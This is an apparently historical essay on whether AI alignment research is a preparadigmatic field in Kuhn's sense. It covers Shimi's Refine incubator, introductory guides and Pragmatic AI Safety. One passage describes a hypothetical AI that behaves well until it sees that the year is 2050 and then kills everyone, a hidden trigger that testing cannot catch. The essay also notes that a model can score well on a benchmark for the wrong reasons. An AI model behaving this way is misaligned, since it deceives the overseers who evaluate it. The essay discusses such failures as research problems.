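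The paper argues that the field must reach normal science to solve alignment. It names three main research directions: assistance games, agent foundations and prosaic alignment. In assistance games, inspired by Stuart Russell's work, an AI tries to help people while still learning what they want. Prosaic alignment deals with systems built by today's methods. The author considers it highly controversial whether any of the three counts as a paradigm, and sees no agreement on which is most likely to succeed.

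The three directions don't fit Kuhn's schools of optics well. Like the results in Shimi's table, they concern different things, so a researcher could accept all of them. Assistance games are about what an AI should aim for, and agent foundations is about what an agent is. All three of the paper's examples of prosaic alignment came from Christiano and his collaborators, and two of them are about how a system answers questions. The paper describes no case in which disagreement about fundamentals kept one group from using another's work. Its best evidence that alignment is preparadigmatic is that the field has no achievement that everyone copies, which is also the most important sign.

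Its other evidence is weaker. The author wrote that most researchers tend to be fundamentally confused about their field, and that people with different agendas admitted this, but the only one quoted is Wentworth. He worked on agent foundations, where MIRI had been professing confusion since 2018. The paper also counts the lack of specialist journals, regular conferences and professorships as a difficulty of the preparadigmatic stage, although Kuhn made an exception for fields that serve an outside need. The author was encouraged that about 400 people were working on AI safety, though a field can grow without coming closer to agreement.

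The paper's most original argument compares alignment to alchemy. Alchemists were confused about their methods but shared the aims of finding the philosophers' stone, lasting youth and a way to turn one metal into another. Like alignment researchers, they were looking for something that did not exist yet and that they expected to transform human life. Chemists later organised their subject around phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, before replacing it with oxygen. The author suggested that researchers might need to find "alignment's phlogiston" before its oxygen, so a first paradigm could be useful even if it was wrong.

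The analogy is discouraging in one way the author did not discuss, which is that chemistry became a science without delivering the philosopher's stone or eternal youth. Chemists were free to drop those aims, but alignment researchers can't give up on safe AI and say their field has matured. Wentworth's complaint in 2024 was roughly that they had done this, by forming a paradigm around problems they could solve.

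The short essay, also from 2022, is about how to speed up science. Its author had asked everyone they met, and the best answer seemed to be the most trivial one, to build more models and test them. They doubted that alignment was as peculiar as Shimi had made it sound. In their view, people working on a problem tend to think it unique, much as people think themselves unique, and comparing it with other episodes in the history of science might correct this. But the author also wrote that theory comes first in most of science, and that work without a theory is engineering. They concluded that there was "no royal road to alignment", meaning no shortcut around empirical work. When a reader asked what such work would look like, the author pointed to the labs at Redwood Research and Anthropic, which had not waited for the field to agree on a theory.

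### Agreement without a single paradigm

*Disagreements about Alignment*, from 8 August 2022, begins by observing that people in the community often call alignment preparadigmatic. The author took this to imply that the main disagreements would eventually clear up, but saw no reason to expect that unless researchers worked at it.

In ordinary science, the author argued, rival theories predict different results, and experiments gradually eliminate the wrong ones. Quantum mechanics replaced classical physics at small scales because classical physics could not explain the radiation from hot bodies or the way light knocks electrons out of metal. Rival alignment schools disagree about how AGI will behave, and nobody had an AGI to test. The author put researchers' views on a spectrum. Researchers at one end think a method that works on weaker systems will work on AGI, so alignment is a normal science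 and agreement will come by itself. Those at the other end think success with weaker systems is no evidence about AGI. Two researchers at different points on the spectrum could watch the same successful experiment and disagree about whether it had solved the problem.

More research within each school would not help much. A plan to align AGI might combine tools for seeing inside a network, deliberate attacks on the model, and methods for checking answers too hard for a person to judge alone. Building better tools advances the plan but doesn't test whether it would produce a safe AGI. The author called work within a plan "rowing" and work on its foundations "steering".

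Earlier drafts had set "paradigmatic" as the goal. The author dropped the word because it suggested a narrow, rigid framework, and did not want everyone to pursue similar research. The field would instead be "sound" if people agreed on whether each agenda would help to align AGI *if it succeeded*. They could go on disagreeing about which agenda was most likely to succeed. The post proposes several ways to get there:

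- Authors would spell out why their research should reduce the risk. Dan Hendrycks had already designed "X-risk sheets" to go at the end of machine-learning papers for this purpose.
- Critics would look for an agenda's central assumption and try to refute it, as Stuart Armstrong had done for the idea of learning people's values from their behaviour alone.
- A newsletter or journal would collect arguments about foundations, so that newcomers did not have to search through comment threads.
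- Researchers would meet once a year to question the assumptions of their own frameworks.

The author was unsure about most of these, and warned that one influential person's bad judgement could lead everyone to abandon a promising approach.

Quantum mechanics is a poor guide to the author's worry, because physicists already had a paradigm when they adopted it. Kuhn's early electricians, who had none, are a closer match. The author's idea of soundness could help a field like theirs because, according to Kwa, a school has to solve problems its rivals also consider important, and people who agree on what each agenda would achieve if it worked can already list some of those problems.

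### Waiting, building or doing without

Berg wanted to build the paradigm first and do the research inside it. The seminar paper also recommends hurrying the change, by having philosophers clarify concepts such as agency and by using AI models to speed up research. Its author conceded that philosophers have rarely accelerated a science by clarifying its concepts, but thought AI might be different because it shares so many concepts with philosophy, including goals, knowledge and belief. The paper also quotes Kuhn's remark that moving to a new paradigm is "a conversion experience that cannot be forced". The short essay is closer to that remark, arguing that researchers can only do the empirical work, which may or may not produce a paradigm. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that the field needs some agreement about foundations but not a single paradigm.

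Kuhn's history gives Berg the least support, because in it the success comes before the shared framework. A researcher can set out to learn what kind of solution other schools would admire, and to produce one, but can't decide for those schools that the problem is settled. Berg's opening statements and the proposals for spelling out assumptions help researchers learn what other schools would admire, and they would be just as useful if no paradigm ever arrived.

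There is also a case for waiting. One commenter on the August post agreed that alignment was preparadigmatic but thought researchers should concentrate on one foundational question, whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to AGI. The commenter expected it to carry over better as systems improved, since an AI just short of AGI should not differ much from AGI. If so, experiments would settle more of the schools' disagreements as AGI came closer, but researchers would have less time to use the results.

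## Refine, Conjecture's incubator for conceptual researchers, 2022

Adam Shimi tried to create more schools of alignment while Berg was looking for questions that every school could share. Shimi did this at Conjecture, a London start-up that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced on 8 April 2022. They made it a for-profit company to raise money quickly for alignment research, both conceptual work and experiments on language models.

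A week later Shimi announced Refine, a three-month incubator for people who wanted to become independent conceptual researchers. He had room for four or five. Each would get travel, housing and about $3,000 a month after tax. They would spend the three months looking for a "research bet", an idea promising enough to deserve another six months of funded work. Participants did not have to follow Conjecture's agenda, and Shimi did not want them to work on his own ideas.

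Shimi thought existing training left out conceptual researchers. AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS (now MATS) mostly placed newcomers under an established researcher to work on that researcher's problems, which Shimi called an "accelerated PhD". When a reader asked what made research conceptual, he explained that most newcomers to alignment were running experiments, often useful ones, while few were trying to formulate a solution or clarify the main ideas. He counted Paul Christiano as conceptual, although Christiano worked on systems built by current methods.

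### From a hard problem to many framings

Shimi gave his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, published on 20 July 2022. He argued that alignment was unusually hard, that people had often solved hard scientific problems by combining partial answers from many framings, and that no existing approach looked sufficient. He concluded that the field needed many more people working from different starting points.

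For the first step he relied on an essay from June. Researchers in most fields can take certain things for granted, and Shimi listed six that they should not take for granted in alignment:

| Usual assumption | Why it may fail for alignment | Another field where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| There is a limit to what a design must withstand | Only physics limits how strongly a future AI could act on the world | Distributed computing, where a message may take any length of time to arrive |
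| Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | AI that powerful does not exist yet | Geology and archaeology |
| They can fail and try again | The first failure could be catastrophic | Preventing nuclear war |
| The future can be predicted by averaging over what is possible now | Powerful AI would bring about states of the world that used to be improbable | Finance, where one extreme event can outweigh everything before it |
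| They can study the problem in isolation | An AI could exploit whatever the simplified version leaves out | Computer security, where a chip's power use can give away secrets |
| An intervention has a straightforward effect | A system that is pursuing something finds another route when one is blocked | Cancer treatment, where tumours adapt if a drug blocks only some signalling pathways |

Some of these failures make others worse. Researchers could get around the second by waiting until powerful AI exists, but the third makes waiting dangerous. Shimi thought that other fields faced each difficulty separately and that only alignment faced all six together. He asked readers to examine the assumptions, not necessarily to reject them. An appendix gave Conjecture's own position that all six would fail by default.

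All six entries depend on the expectation that AI will drastically reshape the world. Researchers who expect methods that work on weaker systems to carry over to AGI would dispute most of the table, so only part of the field accepted Refine's first premise. The table also describes how difficult alignment is, and a very difficult field can still have an accepted framework.

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, published in April, Shimi wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but wanted more work on nearly all of them. He went through seven research programmes, giving his doubts about each and then what it had taught the field. He was unsure, for example, whether Wentworth's natural abstractions existed, but thought the idea had improved the discussion of how easily an AI could get human values slightly wrong. He pointed out that Copernicus's system did not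 at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. He also argued that each angle on a problem gives diminishing returns, so a field should want a variety of researchers rather than ten copies of its best one.

One commenter mostly agreed but thought that variety should come from many people thinking carefully. Researchers who aimed for variety might end up with "a lot of wacky approaches". The commenter accepted that many great ideas had first looked like garbage, but bet that a lot of garbage had looked like garbage too, and asked whether anyone could have told them apart at the time. The historical examples were also a problem because a strange idea in chemistry counts as a success if it solves any important problem, whereas an idea in alignment has to help with alignment. Shimi gave no figures for how often unpromising ideas fail, so his examples show only that such ideas sometimes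 succeed.

Another commenter, a colleague, noted that mathematicians had sometimes settled a problem by proving it unsolvable, and wanted at least a few people to try this with alignment. Shimi had not mentioned the possibility in his essay. He said he was open to it and sent the colleague a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

*When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, from 27 July, takes his best historical case for many framings from Hasok Chang's history of chemistry. When an electric current passes through water, hydrogen appears at one wire and oxygen at the other, which may be inches away. If the current were splitting water molecules, both gases should appear in the same place. Some chemists proposed that electricity carried one of the gases invisibly across the gap. Others imagined chains of molecules that swapped partners all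 the way along. Johann Ritter thought that each kind of electricity combined with water to make a different gas, without splitting the water. The dispute went unsettled for decades. Svante Arrhenius eventually drew on three rival systems, taking charged ions from one and the idea that molecules split spontaneously from another. Chang argued that forcing an early consensus would have blocked this route.

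The same essay describes a field that did well with one framing. Comparative linguists have always reconstructed lost languages such as Proto-Indo-European by assuming that related languages descend from a common ancestor and differ mainly because their sounds changed. Later evidence has confirmed some of their very specific predictions. Shimi concluded that several framings are worth pursuing when more than one is reasonably productive. He had not yet worked out how to tell whether alignment met this condition, and he listed that problem among the "next (massive) steps". By then he had chosen Refine's participants.

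### The word and its premises

Shimi did not call alignment preparadigmatic or mention paradigms in the announcement, in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, or in the later retrospective. He came closest in July, when he wrote that "none of the current approaches appears to yield a full solution" and that the field needed "significantly more people attacking it from a lot different angles". He also told newcomers they did not have to read all the earlier literature because "the field has more breadth than depth".

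Conjecture did use Kuhn's vocabulary elsewhere, but not to call alignment preparadigmatic. The launch announcement promised historical research to put "our current paradigms and assumptions into perspective", which implies that alignment already had several paradigms. In a September footnote, Shimi and colleagues said that Kuhn's scientific revolutions had not much excited French philosophers, who had known a similar idea from Gaston Bachelard for decades. A reader later placed alignment explicitly in Kuhn's "pre-paradigmatic period", in a comment on *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, which Shimi wrote for one of Refine's writing days. Refine is evidence that people acted on ideas close to the label, but not that Shimi was spreading the term.

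### Three obstacles and a design

Shimi saw three reasons why so few newcomers developed approaches of their own. First, beginners mentored by an established researcher absorbed that person's view of what the problem was and then found it hard to see it differently. Second, many people had mistaken beliefs about the entry requirements, for example that a conceptual researcher must master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning. Third, feedback was scarce. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum, and beginners seldom knew anyone to ask.

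The first obstacle is hard to reconcile with calling the field preparadigmatic, because Shimi was complaining that the individual schools passed on their frameworks too well. In Kuhn's account, students acquire a paradigm in much the same way, from their teachers' model problems. If a few months with a mentor could shape how someone saw alignment, then the mentor's school already had something like a paradigm in the sense Kuhn adopted in 1969.

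Shimi's remedy was a generalist mentor who could see some value and some faults in almost any approach, and he took that role himself for the first cohort. He selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for access to "weird and different ideas and frames", and only then for knowledge of alignment. They would spend two weeks on the history of science and on how alignment research produces knowledge. The first week's reading included Shimi's *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (2022), which begins from an economist's division of painters into young geniuses, who start with a clear goal, and old masters, who experiment.

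For the remaining ten weeks they would repeat a cycle. A participant brought an idea, and the two of them discussed what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw no way to improve it, the participant wrote it up and started on something else. Otherwise the questions it raised became the next idea.

Shimi ruled out another course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, as a source of new approaches partly because its designer's assumptions strongly influenced it. The same objection applied in part to Refine, where Shimi chose the participants, wrote most of the teaching material and gave the feedback.

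He planned a sensible check on the results. Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth agreed to read the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. These five researchers worked on quite different things, so an idea that excited all of them would have come close to what Thomas Kwa later asked for, a result that researchers from other schools recognise as progress.

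### The cohort and its posts

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Refine, which ran from August to October 2022. The programme began in France for administrative reasons, then moved to London. Its participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to the field.

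Shimi set days when everyone had to publish something. The first two were on 13 and 20 August, and the third, in mid-September, became a "Day/Week". For the first day, Bricman wrote "Steelmining via Analogy", which proposed deliberately looking for the useful mistake that a research direction hints at. Alignment researchers often say that interpretability is like neuroscience for AI models. Bricman thought that a good analogy like this would let them reuse years of another field's work, which mattered most if little time was left. His later "Representational Tethers" was about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones. For the second day, Chin asked what would happen if people treated AI safety like safety in other kinds of engineering.

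LessWrong's page on Refine lists 19 posts by participants. Bricman wrote eight of them, Chin seven, Gietelink Oldenziel three and Linsefors one. Shimi's announcement of the incubator got 144 points and his retrospective 108, while no participant's post got more than 54. The participants' four highest-scoring posts were Gietelink Oldenziel's "All the posts I will never write" and three by Chin: an admission of having missed the crux of the alignment problem, a review of a course on machine-learning safety, and a guide for newcomers.

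This fits what the commenter on Berg's series suspected, that forum readers reward calls for new approaches more than the approaches themselves. But Shimi was also much better known than most of the participants, and news of a paid programme interests people who wouldn't read a long research proposal. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations.

### "0/5"

Shimi published Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) on 24 November, a few weeks after the programme ended. He had wanted to produce researchers comparable to Wentworth, Christiano or Kosoy, each with their own radically different agenda. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from existing work. One was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.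 Shimi scored the results "0/5" against his original aim and wrote that the pilot had failed.

He blamed himself for not pursuing the aim hard enough. He had advertised on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, so he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also fell short on at least one of the traits he now considered essential, which included generating ideas and coping with the strain of independent work. He had spent much of the programme discussing his own theories of alignment, and now thought he should have started with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it. Participants who understood the problem earlier would have needed less help making their ideas relevant.

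Refine's participants also published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, by Shimi's count, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants had ended with a deep understanding of the problem. He admitted in a footnote that others had been negative, but gave the praise extra weight because the field was so negative in general. That weighting is generous to Refine. He also did not report whether the five evaluators were excited by the research, the test he had announced in July.

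Zero successes out of five is very weak evidence about how hard it is to produce new approaches. Suppose each participant independently had a one-in-five chance of founding a new agenda, which would be impressive in a field with only a handful of such people. A cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time, and even with a 45% chance each, about once in twenty. Shimi also had no figures to compare the result with. When a reader asked whether SERI MATS or similar programmes had statistics on how many conceptual researchers they produced, he knew of none. It is also early to judge a research agenda a few weeks after a three-month programme.

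The result is even weaker evidence about whether alignment had a paradigm. Five new agendas would have shown only that clever people can disagree with their predecessors, which also happens in physics. If anything, the failure suggests that alignment fit Kuhn's description of a preparadigmatic field slightly less well. A newcomer to a field as divided as early electricity research should find it easy to start another school. Refine encouraged its participants to do so for three months, and the two who had settled on a research bet ended up near existing approaches. Refine recruited its participants from the same few forums, which probably explains much of this.

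### Why Shimi stopped

Shimi planned no second cohort, partly because fully pursuing the original aim would take more effort. He also thought that SERI MATS was "doing a great job of scaling conceptual alignment research" and might adopt some of his ideas. In July he had criticised MATS for passing on its mentors' assumptions. He did not withdraw that criticism, but he told a commenter that MATS now seemed to be giving scholars a broader view of the field as well as their mentor's frame, and that he had advised its organisers on the history of science. When he first thought of Refine, most such programmes did not exist or were not well established, and people outside America had none to attend in person. He expected MATS's main gap to be recruiting people from very different backgrounds, which he thought might be filled by PIBBSS, a fellowship that brought in researchers from other disciplines.

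His other reason was that he had become suspicious of training researchers as a goal, because it left the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation. He expected little time, and his epistemology team had a plan for working on the question directly. Leaving it to others might have made sense if there were decades to spare, or if he had no ideas himself. That autumn, the team had interviewed Refine's participants and researchers from several schools, and found that people often struggled with the same four things: running experiments, formalising intuitions, combining scattered insights into one frame, and proving theorems.

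In a review of its first eight months, published the day before Shimi's retrospective, Conjecture (2022) described Refine as better at building the field than at research. It also judged that its epistemology team had mostly pointed to the hard problem without making progress on it. The company still believed that the field needed many different approaches, but it did not have the money to fund them itself, so it would concentrate on "a unifying agenda".

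### Critics and aftermath

In June 2023 an anonymous group called Omega published a long critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, mostly about the company's leadership, growth and research, which the group considered low quality. On Refine, the critics only repeated Shimi's own conclusion that it had not met its goals. But they also advised against independent research in general, which Refine had been preparing people for, because they thought it a poor fit for most people. When a reader suggested that they might be judging Conjecture by a rival view of the field, they replied that they favoured no specific paradigm and wanted a diversified research agenda, as Shimi did, though they disagreed with him about who should provide that variety.

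Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, but they agreed that their research output had been weak and noted that they had already said so publicly. They did not mention Refine. Conjecture thought it had spent too much effort making its posts clear and polished, while the critics found many of them hard to understand. The critics wanted Conjecture to meet the standard of a machine-learning workshop paper, but the company had been writing mainly for the Alignment Forum, where no such standard applied. This dispute is better evidence than Refine's results that alignment researchers lacked shared standards.

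Conjecture's best-known new frame came from its staff, in a post called "Simulators" published under the pseudonym janus. The post describes language models like GPT as simulating many possible characters instead of pursuing their own goals. It was popular, but Conjecture reported that experienced researchers who already had strong intuitions about such models did not find it helpful. Omega had the impression that most people working on language models had already been thinking along similar lines.

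The people behind janus left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers left after Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI of limited power that reasons the way humans do. By December 2024 the company was publishing a roadmap for what it called cognitive software. The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page, last edited in November 2025, describes the incubator in the past tense.

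## Introductory guides and Pragmatic AI Safety, 2022

In autumn 2022, two guides for beginners introduced alignment as a preparadigmatic field before describing its research agendas. On 22 September, Callum McDougall and a writer who posts as L Rudolf L published "AI Risk Intro 2: Solving The Problem", which opens with a section headed "A Pre-Paradigmatic Field". Chin Ze Shen, one of Refine's five participants, published "A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field" on 4 November.

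Wentworth had written his career guide for people about to become researchers, who would soon find out for themselves how much the field agreed on. McDougall and L Rudolf L wrote for readers who barely knew the field, and referred anyone who had already taken a course to a fuller survey. Their readers had little to check the description against, so they had to rely largely on the definition and the reasons given with it.

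### A definition from a psychology dictionary

Chin credited the definition to "APA", the American Psychological Association, whose dictionary of psychology has an entry for preparadigmatic science. Berg had used the same definition early in 2022. The definition describes "a science at a primitive stage of development" that has not yet "achieved a paradigm" or reached a consensus about its subject matter and how to approach it.

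McDougall and L Rudolf L named no source for their definition, but its last sixteen words are identical to the APA's. They changed "primitive" to "early" and left out the words about achieving a paradigm. They could have taken the wording from the APA's dictionary or from someone who had quoted it, such as Berg.

The cut is understandable, since "before a paradigm" tells a beginner very little about what "preparadigmatic" means. But the shortened definition leaves consensus as the only test. Even the full APA definition does not mention a model achievement, which in Kuhn's account comes before consensus.

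The dictionary's standard also includes agreement about the "true nature" of the subject, which Kuhn did not require. By that standard, the chemists who shared Dalton's rules but argued over atoms would still have been preparadigmatic.

### No precedent and perhaps no second try

McDougall and L Rudolf L argued that alignment was a strange field because the risk had almost no precedent, unlike nuclear war or climate change, and because a failure on the first try might be fatal. Nuclear war is a poor contrast because no two nuclear powers have fought one, and Shimi had used preventing it as an example of a problem that allows no second attempt.

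To explain how these reasons affected the field, McDougall and L Rudolf L cited a passage by Paul Christiano. Christiano wrote that people usually solve technical problems by trying something and fixing what fails, and that failures also settle disputes about method, though very slowly. But he argued that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events might not force anyone to solve it until it is too late. Researchers would then have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for "some of the highest-level questions". McDougall and L Rudolf L concluded that "for these reasons" the field had no consensus on how to tackle the problem, or even on which parts of it mattered most.

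A lack of feedback explains why a disagreement might last, but it does not by itself produce one. Pure mathematicians don't get feedback from the physical world either, and they mostly agree on what counts as a proof. Christiano was also talking about only some questions. Researchers could test many others. The guide describes one such test, in which OpenAI trained a version of its language model GPT-3 on human feedback and found it much more helpful than the original. Researchers could have accepted that result even if they disagreed about superintelligence.

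The guide's better evidence is in its survey of the field. It borrows six categories from an overview by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who sorted work by why people expect it to help:

- work on a specific story of how AI could cause a catastrophe
- plans for building safe AGI
- work that should help in many different scenarios
- deconfusion
- governance
- recruiting and training more researchers

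Most of these categories do not compete. A governance researcher needs somebody to invent the safety methods that a policy would require, and interpretability can belong to more than one category. The exception is deconfusion, which, according to the guide, people do because they think the field's basic concepts are so unclear that any present work is "plausibly not helpful and definitely not reliable". Anyone who believes this has a reason not to build on results from the other categories. McDougall and L Rudolf L thought that deconfusion had "maybe the least clear path to impact". Kuhn's account requires this kind of disagreement, though the guide does not offer it as evidence that alignment is preparadigmatic.

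The post received no comments on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. The first half of the overview, an entry in a contest for public materials on AI safety, had received 13 comments on LessWrong. One reader disliked an opening line about climate change, nuclear weapons and Vladimir Putin, and the authors removed it. No one asked them to defend their description of the field. The first half also appears in *Best introductory overviews of AGI safety*, a reading list on the Effective Altruism Forum, beside work by Christiano and Yudkowsky.

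### From one text to the next

Alignment posts that assumed background knowledge had confused Chin, who wrote the guide as "the post I never had". Chin made a stronger claim than McDougall and L Rudolf L, writing that researchers disagreed about the problem itself as well as the solutions. Chin also wrote that the field was organised around individual researchers and groups whose agendas rested on very different versions of the problem.

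The guide includes a little direct evidence that the field's concepts were unsettled. Artificial general intelligence is supposed to mean a machine that can act intelligently in many domains, superintelligence is supposed to mean one that is much smarter than the best human minds, and transformative AI is supposed to mean one that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Chin reported that people sometimes used all three terms loosely for any AI much more powerful than humans. This loose usage makes posts hard for beginners to follow, but people in settled fields talk loosely too.

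Chin added two qualifications that McDougall and L Rudolf L had not made. First, some people preferred to call the field "non-paradigmatic", because the nature of the problem might never be settled and researchers might never converge. Second, the variety of approaches could be "a feature instead of a bug", since different researchers would make progress on different ways that AI could fail. This is close to Shimi's reason for running Refine, although Shimi had not used the label "preparadigmatic" to explain the programme.

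The guide then describes the field's "paradigms" and "paradigm shifts". MIRI's early work assumed an AI that improved itself by rewriting its own source code. When deep learning took off, more researchers turned to systems built by current methods, then to the insides of neural networks and to language models, and more recently to AI that might resemble a brain. A field that has had paradigm shifts must have had paradigms. Chin's account is consistent if a "paradigm" is just one school's framework, as Kuhn came to accept in 1969, but a reader would not expect that meaning from the dictionary definition.

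These shifts also differed from the ones in Kuhn's histories. Chin attributed them largely to advances in deep learning, so researchers moved because a different kind of AI looked likely, not because one school had solved a problem that troubled the others. The guide ends with the observation that almost everyone in the field agreed on its purpose, as the alchemists had on theirs, in that they accepted that AI could become much more powerful, that this could go badly, and that people could do something about it now.

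"Decomposing alignment to take advantage of paradigms", a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum after February 2023, is an example of the label passing from one text to another. Its author called alignment preparadigmatic and, as the only evidence, quoted Chin's guide, including the APA definition and the next four sentences. The quotation stops just before Chin's sentence calling the variety of approaches a feature. Kuhn's idea therefore reached the post through a psychology dictionary and a beginner's guide, and none of the three texts added an example of two schools being unable to use each other's results.

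The author called alignment preparadigmatic to explain why money could not easily solve it. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia and much of the world's open-source software by working in parallel, but parallel work is difficult when people do not agree on the task. The author proposed splitting alignment into two tasks, at least one of which researchers in existing fields would know how to approach.

The first task is mathematical. Let *f* be a function, expressible as a formula of arithmetic, that gives every string of text a score between 0 and 1. Researchers must find an efficient algorithm that takes *f* and outputs a string they expect to score higher than anything a person or organisation could produce by trying to maximise *f*. The author excluded people with cryptographic secrets, presumably because *f* could reward a password that only they knew. The second task is to express human values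 as such a function, perhaps by describing what an idealised reasoner would value instead of listing the values. Researchers would then give this function to the algorithm and ask for a plan. The plan should at least score better than "do nothing", since any person could write that.

Computer scientists could probably agree on what would count as success at the first task, but they might disagree about whether success would help with alignment. The author admitted choosing the split by intuition. A string with a high score could still harm whoever reads it if the function leaves out something people care about. The author also deliberately left embedded agency, which MIRI considered central, out of the first task. Shimi had warned in 2021 against fixing the definition of the problem and then setting everyone to work on it. This proposal carries that risk, but it gives researchers a clear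 target.

People who wrote for learners still disagreed about whether the variety of research agendas was a problem. In *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, Charbel-Raphaël (2024) described alignment research as a mix of agendas that needed more unity and whose supporters often considered one another's work hopeless. A commenter replied that the field should want a mix because there was so much uncertainty about the risks.

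### Research that many people can do

Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks had already raised the problem of parallel work in May 2022 in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, and Woodside had taken leave from an undergraduate degree at Yale to work with him. They thanked Berg, among others, for comments.

Woodside and Hendrycks applied the label to only part of the field. They wrote that "many older approaches", centred on mathematics and theory, were still preparadigmatic because their researchers were unsure which concrete directions to pursue. Those approaches had made little progress, and deep learning was poorly suited to the precise, universal descriptions that some of the researchers wanted. Safety teams at AI companies worked on deep-learning systems and got faster feedback from experiments, but their work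 often made the systems more capable too.

Woodside and Hendrycks thought that preparadigmatic work was hard to divide among many people, and that it would be dangerous to have many people doing safety work that also sped up AI. Machine learning was advancing quickly. In 2012, engineers had trained AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, on two graphics processors, and by 2022 they were using thousands for the largest models. Woodside and Hendrycks therefore wanted a kind of safety research that many people could do without making AI more capable. They meant it to add to the existing approaches, including the preparadigmatic ones, not replace them.

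Woodside and Hendrycks took as their model the machine-learning community, whose methods had produced protein-structure prediction and superhuman poker play. Its researchers break long-term goals into small, testable problems, measure contributions objectively, and have to convince anonymous reviewers. This is close to Kuhn's normal science. Berg had tried to derive a paradigm from the goals of alignment, and Wentworth hoped to discover one in a theory of agents. Woodside and Hendrycks instead proposed to borrow machine learning's working habits. Researchers could start at once on problems such as making models honest, detecting unusual inputs, and resisting deliberate attacks.

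Woodside and Hendrycks stated in their introduction, without much argument, that preparadigmatic research does not scale. Wentworth, by contrast, had expected newcomers to be able to work on selection theorems in parallel with little preparation. Few seem to have done so, which is some evidence for Woodside and Hendrycks's claim.

The bigger question is whether the dangerous parts of alignment can be turned into measurable problems. In safety research, unlike in poker, the score only stands in for the goal, so a model can score well for the wrong reasons. Redwood Research, for example, trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and cut the share of such continuations from 2.4% to 0.003%. McDougall and L Rudolf L followed their account of this project with a hypothetical AI that behaves well until it sees convincing evidence that the year is 2050, and then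 kills everyone. If researchers can't fool the AI about the date, they can't trigger the failure in a test. Solving small measurable problems is a good way to make progress only if the problems include failures like this, or if solving them teaches researchers about such failures.

Woodside and Hendrycks also hoped to use measurement to avoid making AI more capable. A better model of the world, for example, may help an AI avoid unintended side effects, but it also makes the AI better at nearly everything else. They wanted researchers to show that a method improved a safety measure without raising general ability, instead of relying on intuition about whether the work was good for safety overall.

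Pragmatic AI Safety argued that technical work was not enough, because accidents often have several interacting causes, including social pressure, weak regulation and a poor safety culture. It therefore objected to judging a project only by its direct effect on a specific risk. This position makes it easier to justify work with indirect benefits, such as drawing more machine-learning researchers into safety, but harder to show that a project is useless.

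Hendrycks wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt for an academic audience. The fifth post in the series explains that many academics would have been unwilling to consider existential risk at length, and it revisits many of the same problems with that risk in view. Hendrycks was counting on researchers to work on these problems even if they didn't share his reason for solving them. This could bring in far more people than the alignment forums had. But researchers who have never considered existential risk would have trouble noticing when a benchmark no longer has anything to do with it.

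One commenter on the introduction, who had moved from academia to industry, liked the proposal but was wary of two of the precedents. The commenter thought competition could encourage researchers to hide unfinished work and leave out their dead ends. Woodside and Hendrycks had listed long track records as necessary for success, but the commenter doubted that the field had decades to build reputations. The commenter added that academic fields can get stuck with an outdated paradigm, because established professors reject papers and grant proposals based on a new one until they retire.

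## How forum curation, reviews and links carried the term

John Wentworth published *Selection Theorems* and his career guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, within eight weeks of each other in autumn 2021. Only the career guide calls alignment preparadigmatic. Because the two posts had the same author and first appeared on the same forum, comparing them helps separate the spread of the word from the spread of Wentworth's research.

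### Votes and moderators

LessWrong's home page ranks recent posts by the formula that Hacker News, a technology site, uses to balance a post's score against its age. Early votes matter most because they keep a new post in view. GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the career guide first among the posts of November 2021, with 356 points. Aella's "Frame Control" had 329, and a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AGI had 328. *Selection Theorems* had 133, and 51 on the Alignment Forum's separate count.

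The gap is weak evidence of what readers thought of the label. The guide described a well-paid job that many of them might want, and they could follow it without any mathematics.

Moderators also choose posts to curate. In *Brief comment on featured*, a user asked a moderator why individuals should pick the featured posts when the site had karma. The moderator planned to rely on karma for much of the sorting but wanted moderators to contribute too. One reason, according to the site's early guidelines, was that when thousands of people vote, nobody has much incentive to think for long about any one vote.

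A moderator curated the career guide. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, the home page displays the three most recently curated posts, which gives each of them about a week there. As of January 2025, more than half of the subscribers to the curation emails typically opened them. In a note under the guide, the moderator explained that it matched their own idea of how people get into independent research, that people with better judgement on the subject had endorsed it, and that the field needed more good independent researchers. The moderator also liked that Wentworth had said who should not take this path. Curation brought readers to a post containing the term, but the note does not mention paradigms or give any sign that the moderator agreed with the term.

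None of the 28 comments under *Selection Theorems* is a curation notice, so moderators probably did not curate it. Its seven tags, which include "Research Agendas", "Inner Alignment" and one for selection theorems, may have helped people find it later. All seven name subjects, so someone browsing them would learn what Wentworth was working on but not that he considered the field preparadigmatic.

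### The 2021 review

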